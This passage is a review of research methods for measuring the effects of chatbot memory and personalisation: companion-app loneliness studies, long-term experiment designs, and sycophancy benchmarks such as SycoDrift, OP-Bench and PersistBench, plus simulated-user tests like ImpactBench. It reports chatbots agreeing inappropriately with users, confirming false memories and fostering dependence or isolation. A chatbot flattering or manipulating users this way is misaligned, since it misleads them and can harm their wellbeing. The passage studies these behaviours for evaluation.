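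The biggest problem is that people may start using a chatbot just as their lives change. Someone may download Replika the week after a breakup, and matching on the previous year will barely account for the breakup, because 51 of the 52 weeks were normal. Their posts would probably have become lonelier even without Replika. Yuan and colleagues plotted the groups' trends before the start date and saw no systematic divergence, but this can't show that the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards without the chatbot.

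The start date is also only the date of someone's first post about Replika, which may be long after they began using it. Some people may have first posted because something had gone wrong with the app. For example, many users were distressed when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, and anyone who joined a forum to complain would appear to have become unhappy after starting to use Replika.

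The researchers also collected people's entire timelines, which presumably include their posts about Replika. A person who writes about her Replika and why she wanted one may use the same words as people on a loneliness forum, even if she is no lonelier than she was last year. The software was about 90% accurate in tests on posts from the kind of forum it had learned from, but a change of six posts in a thousand could easily come from people writing about a different subject.

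*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal of a feature as a natural experiment, comparing forum posts from before and after. Replika's owners chose the date, so users' moods can't explain the timing. But the comparison measures the harm of losing part of a companion, which could be large even if having the companion did no harm.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to a companion chatbot for three weeks, so Yuan and colleagues go too far when they argue that doing this would be neither practical nor ethical. Still, few ethics boards would let researchers assign a lonely person to an artificial partner for a year. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. One said that because of Replika she saw no need for friends, while another had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend. Interviews like these help explain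 how harm might happen but can't show how often it does.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, 237 of whom also shared their chats. People who said they used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing (β = −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among people who used the app intensively or disclosed more to the chatbots.

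Participants could choose only one main use. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that just under 12% chose companionship, but 50% described their chatbots with words like friend, companion or romantic partner. Many people in the comparison group were therefore also getting company from a chatbot, which makes the comparison less clear.

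Because the study surveyed people only once, it also can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, as one would expect if lonely people seek out chatbots. The study therefore doesn't support the headlines about AI making people lonelier.

None of this research compares a personalised chatbot with a generic one. Folk and Dunn compared more social use with less, Yuan and colleagues compared Replika users with people who posted about other things, and Zhang and colleagues compared people who used the same app for different reasons. If Replika does make people lonelier, its memory might be responsible, but so might its affectionate manner or the hours people spend on it.

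### Keeping memory from a random group

When a company launches a memory feature, it can leave a randomly chosen group of users without it for months or years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, known as a holdout, and uses it to study how online adverts affect users' welfare. People in the holdout see none of the changes from Facebook's thousands of tests, so the company can measure the combined effect of those changes over a long period.

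A holdout for chatbot memory could detect very small effects. With 100,000 people in each group, a comparison of averages would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues couldn't rule out effects on emotional health of up to about 0.07 standard deviations.

A company's logs record how much people type but not how lonely they are. If 5% of each group answered a questionnaire, the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 0.056, which is still good. But people who like the product may be more likely to answer, and memory may affect how much they like it.

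Another problem is that some people in the memory group would turn memory off, and some in the holdout would move to a competing chatbot that has memory. Researchers should still compare everyone as originally assigned, because people who do either are not a random selection. This comparison measures the effect of being offered memory, which will usually be smaller than the effect of using it.

The company also has to decide which personalisation features the holdout group keeps. If only memory is turned off, users in that group may still have custom instructions or connected email accounts. The experiment would then measure what memory adds to an already personalised chatbot, and a null result wouldn't show that personalisation is harmless.

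### Launching memory in one place at a time

Companies often release features country by country or give them to paying customers first. Researchers can treat this as an experiment using difference-in-differences, which compares how much users with the feature change and how much users without it change over the same period. If Canada gets memory in January and the UK gets it in July, the UK is the comparison group for the first six months. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the feature. This is less likely to hold than with random assignment because countries have their own politics and holidays, and less likely still when the first group is paying customers, because they chose to pay.

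The method can go badly wrong after July. Suppose memory makes people lonelier by half a point for every month they have it, and nothing else changes. Between July and the following January, loneliness in the UK rises by 3 points. It also rises by 3 points in Canada, where memory is still having its effect, so an analyst who uses Canada as the comparison group calculates

$$3 - 3 = 0$$

and concludes that memory is harmless, although it has harmed people in both countries. A standard regression on a staggered launch can include comparisons like this without the analyst noticing. The remedy is to compare each country only with places that don't have memory yet. But once the last country gets the feature no such places remain, so a launch staggered over six months can reveal at most six months of effects.

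### Giving both groups the same chatbot afterwards

In a long experiment, the immediate effect of a feature can hide slower changes in its users. Google had this problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect of showing more adverts varies with the season and with other updates. Even small variations can be larger than the learning they wanted to measure, and they found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistics.

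The researchers instead added a post-period to the experiment. After one group had seen more adverts for about three months, both groups went back to the same version, so any remaining difference between them has to come from what they experienced earlier. The researchers also compared the groups under identical conditions before the experiment, to check that random assignment had worked.

More adverts can appear to bring in more money in short-term tests, but people who see poor adverts learn to ignore them. Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, partly because of such long-term effects.

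For a personalised chatbot, the same method would measure the lasting effect of past personalisation, which is the term $Y(G, H_P) - Y(G, H_G)$ from the earlier discussion of baselines. In an invented example, a company randomly assigns 10,000 people to use a chatbot with or without memory for six months, then gives everyone the version without it. Loneliness is measured on a 100-point scale, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20.

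| When the company asks | Memory group | Generic group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| After six months | 44.0 | 41.0 | 3.0 |
| One month after memory ends | 42.5 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Six months after memory ends | 41.4 | 41.0 | 0.4 |

With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error of each difference is

$$20 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5000}} = 0.4$$

One month after the memory feature is turned off, half of the original difference remains, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.3 points. After six months the interval is −0.4 to 1.2 points, so the lasting harm may have disappeared or may only have become too small to detect.

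The method works less well for chatbots than for adverts, because people in the memory group would lose something they had come to rely on, whereas people don't usually miss adverts. The 1.5 points might partly reflect disappointment at that loss. Asking people several times helps, since disappointment should fade, but other effects may fade too. The company could instead give both groups memory afterwards, but one group's chatbot would then have six months of notes and the other's would have none. Starting everyone with an empty memory would make the chatbots identical, though the group that lost its notes might still resent it.

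The post-period also produces no results until the experiment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues avoided this delay by running a second experiment alongside the first. Every day they drew a new random set of users from a large pool that normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. These users and the long-term group saw the same thing that day and differed only in what they had seen before. By comparing the two groups, Google could see habits change while the experiment was still running. They changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

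A chatbot company could copy this only if it had been storing notes about users whose chatbots had no memory, so that the chatbots had something to remember once memory was switched on. Many people would object to that, with good reason. A chatbot that suddenly brought up last month's argument would also shock users, so their experience would differ from that of users whose chatbots had remembered all along.

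### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

When researchers can't wait for a long-term outcome, they can try to predict it. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several early outcomes into one prediction. They tested the method on a California job-training experiment with nine years of data. They could have estimated the programme's long-term effect on employment from the first six quarters alone, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years.

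The method needs two sets of data. One follows people for long enough to observe the late outcome $Y$, and researchers use it to learn how $Y$ depends on the early outcomes $S$ and on people's background characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

The other is a short randomised trial. Researchers calculate $\mu$ for each participant from their early outcomes, and the difference between the arms' average $\mu$ is the predicted long-term effect. In another invented example, a year-long survey shows that people who see friends one fewer evening a week at one month are 2 points lonelier at 12 months. If a month-long trial then finds that chatbot memory reduces time with friends by half an evening a week, the index predicts that memory will make people 1 point lonelier after a year.

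*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions this method needs. The short trial has to be sound, and early outcomes have to be related to late ones in the same way in both datasets. The most demanding assumption is surrogacy, which means that once researchers know a person's early outcomes and background, knowing which arm of the trial they were in doesn't improve the prediction of their later loneliness. The early outcomes therefore have to capture the whole effect of the chatbot's memory on later loneliness.

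An index built from one-month scores is unlikely to capture the long-term effects of a chatbot that keeps learning. Two women could have identical scores after a month, though only one has a chatbot with memory. Over the next 11 months, her chatbot might learn that she likes being told her sister is at fault. She might get used to company that never disagrees with her and start to find her friends tiring. The index could not include these changes because they happened after she answered the questionnaire.

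Changes in users' preferences can also change what their answers mean. A woman in the long survey may say she is satisfied with her social life because she has close friends. After months with an attentive chatbot, another woman might give the same answer because she no longer wants close friends. The index would predict the same future for both.

Surrogacy can fail even if nobody's preferences change. In the invented survey, depression might have made some people see their friends less and be lonelier a year later. The 2 points would then overstate the effect of a lost evening, and the prediction for memory would be too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that, with hidden causes like this, a change that appears to help in the short run can even do harm in the long run. Measuring more early outcomes makes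 the index less likely to miss a way memory affects people, but it doesn't remove hidden causes.

Companies often use a much cruder method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls the "autosurrogate". It takes the short-term effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a constant, as the estimate of the long-term effect on that measure. This method would have misled researchers in two of the trials described earlier, where early differences in engagement and wellbeing had mostly faded by the last measurement.

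The best way to check a prediction of long-term effects is to wait and see whether it comes true. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one month of data and a surrogate index to predict revenue from customers over 18 months, and the estimates were indistinguishable from the real results. To run the same check on loneliness, researchers would need at least one year-long randomised trial of chatbot memory, and success with one version of memory might not carry over to the next. Hohnhold and colleagues also had too few long studies when they tried to predict long-term effects on Google's users. They described having "extremely small data at Google", because each three-month study gave them a single data point.

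## Testing whether knowing the user makes a model agree too much

Researchers can test straight away whether personal information changes a chatbot's replies, without waiting for people to change as they would in a year-long study. They mostly look for sycophancy, the tendency to agree too much with the user.

### One question, asked twice

To see how a user's profile changes a language model's answer, researchers can ask the same question twice, once with the profile in the model's instructions and once in a new conversation without it. In a trial, they can't observe what would have happened to the same people without the treatment, so they have to estimate it from other people.

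Let $y_{mj}(c)$ be 1 if model $m$ agrees where it shouldn't when it answers question $j$ in condition $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $M$ models and $J$ questions, the effect of a profile ($P$) compared with no profile (0) is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[y_{mj}(P) - y_{mj}(0)\right]$$

Suppose one model answers 1,000 questions. The profile turns 100 acceptable replies into sycophantic ones and 30 sycophantic replies into acceptable ones, so $\Delta$ is 70 in 1,000, or 7 percentage points. Models choose their words partly at random, so some replies would flip even if nothing had changed, but those flips go in both directions and cancel out on average.

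Pairing also makes the test more precise. Some questions lead nearly every model to agree with the user and others lead almost none to, but researchers remove this variation by comparing answers to the same question with and without information about the user.

### When agreement is a mistake

A test that counted all agreement would penalise a model for agreeing that the Earth orbits the Sun. It could also make a useful profile look harmful. If a profile lists a user as a nurse, and the model therefore accepts her correct statement about a drug, the model is both agreeing more and right more often.

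In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta count only inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. Their scheme gives every claim a validity label:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
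| Unsupported | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | A claim that rests on faith or a moral framework |
| Unverifiable | My boss yelled at me today |

Claims that can't be verified get a second label, because a claim like "my boss yelled at me" calls for a different reply than a claim that thousands of strangers are plotting against the user. A judge model then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Under fixed rules, the label and the type of reply together determine whether the agreement counts as inappropriate.

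A reply can count as inappropriate agreement under the scheme without saying "you're right". In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. A reply that calls the science complex and still debated counts as inappropriate agreement, because it treats a settled question as open. In another example, a man whose daughter became ill from mould plans to ruin his landlord's ratings with several fake accounts. The scheme allows a reply to sympathise with him, but not to help with the fake reviews.

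The labels can change how a preference for agreement is interpreted. The researchers applied the same scheme to HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. This may not mean that people reward flattery, because in HH-RLHF and two other collections, the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim was valid. In Community Alignment, one of the other two, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply when the user had made an invalid moral claim.

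### SycoDrift's questions and judge

To test personalisation, the Meta researchers built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from invented users. They started with 953 synthetic personas from a public dataset. They had Claude 4.5 Opus identify something in each persona that would make disagreement awkward, then write a message that exploited it. For example, a person with expertise in one field might make a confident claim about another, or someone who expects warmth might treat disagreement as coldness.

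The messages cover five subjects, seven pressure tactics such as flattery and hostility, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to correction, with about 16 messages for each of the 210 combinations. The tactics overlap too much to tell which works best. In a sample of 210 messages, two other models both classified the intended tactic as the dominant one in only 23.3%. The comparison between profiles doesn't depend on telling the tactics apart, because each message appears in every condition.

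Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether replies were sycophantic. To check its judgements, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies, and Gemini matched their majority view on 275 of them, or 92%. On a separate set of 99 replies, it matched the experts' agreed label on 92. All 24 errors in the first set were replies that Gemini flagged as sycophantic but the human majority considered acceptable.

### Any profile, or this person's profile

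The researchers tested 14 models under 13 conditions. In the simplest, the model saw only the message. In the others, it also saw a one-paragraph profile, a 32,000-token conversation, or both. A matched profile described the person the message came from, while a mismatched profile described someone as different from that person as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity.

| Text added to the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points (95% interval) |
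|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 (6.5 to 7.4) |
| Mismatched profile | +0.35 (−0.08 to 0.77) |
| Long conversation with the same person | +1.7 (1.3 to 2.1) |
| Long conversation with a different person | +2.2 (1.8 to 2.6) |
| Long text about maths, science and coding | −1.5 (−1.8 to −1.1) |

With no added text, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, so the matched profile increased the rate by roughly a third. The mismatched profile makes it possible to split the rise into the effect of any persona and the effect of this person's:

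$$6.97 = 0.35 + 6.62$$

About 95% of the rise in agreement depended on the profile matching the user. With a mismatched profile, the model agreed at almost the same rate as with no profile, so the gap between the two profiles came from the matching one raising agreement.

However, the models may be reacting to any relevant profile, whoever it belongs to. Claude wrote each message to exploit a particular persona, and the matched profile contains the facts that the message relies on. A mismatched profile is irrelevant to the message and may contradict it. The researchers didn't test the profile of a similar person. In the news-sorting experiment by Romanova and colleagues, a similar person's history reproduced most of the apparent benefit of a user's own.

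For conversations, the same split gives

$$1.7 = 2.2 + (-0.5)$$

so another person's conversation raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than the user's own. Any personal conversation seems to be enough. A mixture in which only about 10% of the text was personal had much the same effect as one with about 50%. The baseline matters here too. Compared with no text, the user's own conversation added 1.7 points, but compared with technical text of the same length it added 3.2.

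A profile also has less effect as a conversation gets longer. It added 6.97 points when it came directly before the message, 3.87 when 32,000 tokens of technical text came in between, and 1.82 when the text in between was the user's own conversation. If products behave the same way, the risk from a stored profile is greatest at the start of a new chat.

The effect was positive in all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The narrow interval around 6.97 accounts for uncertainty about the questions but not about the choice of models, so a different set of 14 could easily give a different average. The matched profile added about as much when the stakes were high (6.99 points) as when they were medium (6.94).

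The judge's errors could have made the rise look either smaller or larger. If the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \Delta_{\text{true}}$$

where sensitivity is the share of sycophantic replies it flags and specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. In the check on 299 replies these were 100% and 85.7%, which would make the true rise about 8.1 points. But without a profile, the judge flagged only 0.18% of the replies from the least sycophantic model, so it can't be wrongly flagging 14% of every model's acceptable replies. Its errors are probably concentrated on borderline cases. If a profile makes replies gentler and so produces more borderline cases, some of the 6.97 points are judge error.

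### Two weeks of real conversations

The users in SycoDrift are invented, and their opinions are probably easier to infer than those of real users, who reveal less about themselves and do so less consistently. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students asked GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions on the researchers' website. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and the average conversation history was about 34,000 tokens long.

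The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote the posts so that any of the students could plausibly have written them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, so approval was always a mistake and the researchers didn't need to label each claim. However, a model that always blamed the user would get a perfect score.

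A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. The models answered with no context, with unrelated synthetic conversations, with a student's real history, or with a memory profile that a model had generated from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Synthetic conversations | Real history | Memory profile |
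|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no increase reported | not significant | not significant |

Jain and colleagues report the increases as percentages, but they are percentage points. They come from a linear regression on an outcome of 0 or 1, so a coefficient of 0.45 adds 0.45 to the probability of a sycophantic reply. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that means a rise from 30% to about 75%, whereas a relative increase of 45% would mean a rise to only about 44%.

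The regression also has separate terms for how the effect differs for men and for liberals, so the 45 points in the table strictly apply only to the eight of 38 participants who were neither. The average effect for all participants may be similar, because those terms weren't significant.

The large increases with memory profiles are weaker evidence against memory than they appear, because the models were told to personalise when they received the profiles but not when they received the full histories. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. The five-day trial of relationship advice had the same problem. Jain and colleagues could have tested their explanation by giving the models the instruction with an empty profile.

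The effect of real histories looks smaller when compared with that of the synthetic conversations, which contained no information about the students but still made three models more sycophantic. Subtracting the increase caused by the synthetic conversations leaves an effect of 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −1 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 10 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is the least reliable because the model replied with gibberish after some of the long texts, so the researchers had to drop 38% of its real histories and 55% of its synthetic ones.

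GPT 5.1 was the exception, with no significant change from either real histories or memory profiles, but it was already sycophantic in 41% of its replies without any context. It was the newest of the five models, but one model isn't enough to show that newer ones have solved the problem. All 14 models in SycoDrift, including the slightly later GPT-5.2, became more sycophantic with a matched profile.

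### Mirroring a user's politics

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant explanations towards a user's political views. For each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, they asked two models, with and without the student's history, to explain one policy the US government could adopt. The students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale, without being told which one was written with their history.

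Adding the history had no significant effect on average. The estimates were +0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.44) and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini (p = 0.78). But explanations were closer to the student's views when the model could work out the student's politics. Each model had also written a guess at the student's views, and the student had rated its accuracy from −2 to +2, with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy went with explanations that were 0.20 points closer for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini.

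Some of this link may come from the students rather than the models, because a student who rates generously will rate both the guess and the explanation highly. The regression did not control for how students rated the explanations written without their history, so generous rating could look like mirroring in the results.

It's also unclear whether this kind of mirroring is a fault. There are many reasonable policies on taxes, and a conservative user who hears about a conservative policy hasn't been misled. The harm would come from never hearing about the others, and rating a single explanation can't measure that.

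### Facts, values and false memories

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, distinguish three kinds of sycophancy in chatbots with memory:

- Fact-level sycophancy means accepting something false that the user has said or implied.
- Value-level sycophancy means always taking the user's side in a moral or social dilemma.
- Memory-level sycophancy means confirming a memory that the chatbot doesn't have, such as a conversation that never took place.

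Their benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long dialogues involving 20 people, and 400 of the questions test sycophancy. The rest test whether a chatbot brings up irrelevant personal details or keeps repeating the same ones. The researchers tested each model without memory and with four memory systems, which ranged from a simple search through past dialogue to software that builds a portrait of the user. An LLM judge scored each reply for resistance to sycophancy. Scores are reported here on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means more sycophancy.

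| Model | Facts: no memory → with memory | Values: no memory → with memory | False memories: no memory → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 → 38–44 | 83 → 43–51 | 68 → 22–27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 → 56–62 | 88 → 56–67 | 26 → 14–17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 52–60 | 94 → 50–60 | 37 → 17–27 |

Every memory system made every model in the table more sycophantic in all three ways. The drops in score are much larger than the effect in SycoDrift, but the two scales aren't comparable because SycoDrift measures the share of replies that cross a threshold, while OP-Bench averages a graded score. Hu and colleagues' headline figure, a 26.2% to 61.1% drop in scores with memory, is a relative change and also covers the questions about irrelevance and repetition.

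The false-memory scores are the hardest to interpret. The questions contain plausible variations on things the user said. A chatbot might confirm that a user went to Rome because it tends to agree with users, or because it found a note about a trip to Milan and confused the two. The second is a failure of recall and needs a different remedy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 with no memory, so some of the tendency to confirm false memories is present before a memory system is added.

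Hu and colleagues didn't include a condition in which the model was given another person's memories. Their results therefore show the total effect of adding a memory system, but not how much of that effect depends on the memories being the user's own.

### Questions selected to make models fail

*OP-Bench* is one of several recent tests of sycophancy in models with memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains that older tests of memory missed the problem because they mainly measure whether a system finds the right information. A model can find the right note and still defer to it when it shouldn't. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports that memory can amplify sycophancy, based on user errors that its researchers generated to make the test hard.

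*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored memories about a user, then asked them questions that called for a neutral answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the 200 sycophancy questions. Among the more recent models, GPT-5.2 failed on 59%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on 100%.

These rates don't mean that nearly every reply from a chatbot with memory is sycophantic. The researchers used a search algorithm that kept altering memories and questions and favoured the versions that made models fail. They also counted a question as a failure if any one of three replies was sycophantic. If every question were equally tempting, with a probability $p$ that a single reply fails, GPT-5.2's result would imply

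$$1 - (1 - p)^3 = 0.59 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.26$$

The true failure rate for single replies could be higher than 26% if some questions cause failures more often than others, but it can't exceed 59%. Even at 26%, GPT-5.2 would fail often on these questions, though that is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

Measuring the effect of memory also requires comparing failure rates with and without it. Pulipaka and colleagues ran the questions with memory turned off and found substantially fewer failures. The headline rates, measured with memory on, are more useful for comparing models with each other. When six people compared the replies of eight models, their ranking was close to the judge's.

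None of these tests includes the models that the largest AI companies launched in the second half of 2026. SycoDrift also turned off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before it replies. Pulipaka and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of two models and found almost no difference in sycophancy, but both versions were already failing nearly every question.

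### When a profile makes a model disagree more

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personal information can also make models less agreeable. They generated 500 random personas and added them to questions for nine models, without telling the models how to use the personas. A judge compared the replies with and without a persona side by side and chose the one with more of a particular quality. If the persona made no difference, the judge would choose the personalised reply 50% of the time.

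| Quality of the reply | Type of conversation | Personalised reply had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Personal advice | 65.8% |
| Hedging or deference | Personal advice | 70.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | Personal advice | 26.8% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | Moral judgement | 50.9% |
| Openness to the user's opinion | Debate | 70.4% |

When people asked for advice, the personalised replies were warmer and more hesitant, but much more likely to question how the user had described the problem. The model seems to use details from the persona to explain the problem differently. For example, if the user is described as anxious, the model may suggest that anxiety is part of the problem. This isn't flattery, but it could be a poor guess based on little information about the user.

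In debates, giving the models details such as the user's age and gender was enough to make them more open to the user's opinion. In a check with one model, adding neutral text had no effect, so the change wasn't simply due to a longer prompt.

These personas were random and unrelated to the questions, so Kelley and Riedl measured something close to the "any persona" effect, which was almost zero in SycoDrift. The results are compatible because a side-by-side comparison can detect a slight change in tone, while SycoDrift's main measure changes only when a reply's agreement becomes inappropriate. A figure of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of replies were sycophantic, or even that the differences were large.

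Kelley and Riedl's results on moral questions are harder to reconcile with those of Jain and colleagues, because both studies used posts from the same Reddit forum. Kelley and Riedl found no significant change in how any of their nine models assigned responsibility, whereas Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made three of five models far less likely to say the user was wrong. The studies used different models and scoring, and only Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise. That fits the suspicion that the instruction caused much of the effect, although no study has tested this directly.

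### One reply is not a conversation

Most of these tests score a single reply to a fixed message. A real user might push back, and a model that disagreed with the user at first might then agree.

Some evidence suggests that a model's first reply is a reasonable guide to how it behaves later in a conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations with a simulated user and found failure rates close to those for single questions. Kelley and Riedl had one model argue with another for ten rounds. The defending model gave way more often as the rounds went on, but knowing its opponent's profile didn't significantly change how often. It also gave way more when the opponent argued from personal experience, but that depends on what a user says rather than on what the chatbot has stored.

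The stored information stayed fixed in both tests, so they may underestimate the effect of months of use, when feedback between user and chatbot could build up. But the messages in SycoDrift and *PersistBench* were written to provoke sycophancy, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use.

### Telling tailoring from flattery

Kelley and Riedl propose that personalisation should change how a model speaks but not what it presents as true. For example, a model can explain more gently to a nervous user why turmeric won't cure arthritis, but it still has to say that it won't. This rule works well for facts but is too strict for advice, because the right answer to "Should I run a marathon?" depends on how healthy the user's heart is.

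A better question is whether the personal information gives the model a good reason to change its answer. Someone's heart condition is a reason to advise against a marathon, but their belief that they are unusually tough is not a reason to recommend one. This can be hard to judge in a particular reply. If an engineer says that a wall in her house is safe to remove, a model that has her profile can reasonably trust her more than it would trust a stranger. SycoDrift gives a claim the same validity label in every condition. Some of the extra agreement with a matched profile could therefore be justified trust, particularly where a claim is contested or impossible to verify, but that can't justify agreeing with false claims.

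Developers face the same difficulty when they try to filter memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that gave the model only the memories most similar to the question. At its strictest setting, the filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures on questions where the model needed a memory from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to choose the memories barely reduced sycophancy. This is presumably because a user's opinion about a subject is relevant to a question about it, so the model has to receive the opinion without deferring to it.

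Users and judges may differ on whether a reply agrees with the user. Kelley and Riedl warn that people may take a warm, hesitant reply as agreement even when a careful reading shows that the model disagreed.

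## Replacing real users with simulated ones

A simulated user can supply the replies that a benchmark with fixed questions leaves out. It can argue, change the subject and come back the next day.

### How a simulation works

To find out whether a chatbot's memory does harm, researchers could take these steps:

1. Choose a persona and a goal. The persona might be a woman who has fallen out with her sister, and the goal might be to decide whether to go to the sister's birthday party.
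2. Put both in the instructions of the model that plays the user, and let it talk to the chatbot. The chatbot doesn't see these instructions.
3. End the session and save two records. The chatbot's memory system writes its notes, as it would for a customer. The simulated woman needs a record of her own, covering what has happened to her and what she now thinks.
4. Start the next session with both records in place and a new goal, and repeat for as long as the study requires.
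5. Score the transcripts, usually with an LLM judge.
6. Run the whole series again with the same persona and goals but without the chatbot's notes.

In session $k$, the simulated user $U$ and the chatbot $A$ take turns:

$$u_t \sim U(\cdot \mid p, g_k, D_{k-1}, H_{t-1}) \qquad v_t \sim A(\cdot \mid M_{k-1}, H_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message, $v_t$ is the reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. $p$ is the persona, $g_k$ is the goal for that session, $D$ is the simulated user's record of her life, and $M$ is the chatbot's notes. The symbol $\sim$ means that each model samples its message from its probability distribution over possible messages. Leaving $M$ empty in every session gives the generic baseline.

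$D$ is easy to forget, but if nothing the chatbot says can alter it, the simulated woman starts every session as the same person. The simulation could then run for a thousand sessions without showing any feedback between user and chatbot.

### Why researchers do it

One reason to simulate users is the cost of paying real ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for a session that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total. At that rate, a year of weekly sessions would cost about £540 per person.

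Simulation also avoids exposing vulnerable people to harm. No ethics board would let researchers assign people with paranoid thoughts to a chatbot that might encourage those thoughts, but researchers can test the chatbot on a model that imitates such people.

Third, researchers can rerun a simulation from any point. They can copy a simulated woman and all the saved notes at the end of June, then run July twice, once with the chatbot's memory and once without it. No trial can do this with a real person. The two runs give $Y(G, H_P)$, the outcome for someone who loses the chatbot's memory after months of using it, and the outcome if she keeps it.

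The reruns start from identical conditions, but two runs can diverge by chance even if the researchers change nothing. The researchers therefore need many runs to isolate the effect of memory.

### Six turns under pressure

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used simulated users to test ten chatbots for 809 kinds of behaviour. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging people to see their friends, and 349 are harmful, such as calling the user by a pet name. Each behaviour has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version, so the number of conversations is

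$$809 \times 3 \times 2 \times 10 = 48{,}540$$

Claude Sonnet 5 simulates the user in every conversation, so differences between the chatbots can't come from using different simulators. The researchers chose it from six candidates after five experts, who didn't know which model was which, rated how realistic each one was.

A conversation lasts at most six turns. At certain turns the simulator must make a particular move, which the researchers call an anchor. For example, a student who wants the chatbot to choose a course for her might mention in the third turn that enrolment is about to close. Between anchors, the simulator responds freely. Anchors make reruns more alike. When the researchers repeated some conversations, pairs of runs differed in whether they covered the scenario's objectives about 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% without anchors.

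The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for desirable behaviour, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of those that tested for harmful behaviour. Scores varied much more between chatbots for avoiding harm (29.8% to 68.4%) than for being helpful (59.2% to 75.1%). Some of the worst results concern dependence and lost human contact. The chatbots avoided inviting the user to keep talking or come back in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations, and avoided encouraging isolation in 23.3%. These last two figures are rough, because each comes from about 60 conversations.

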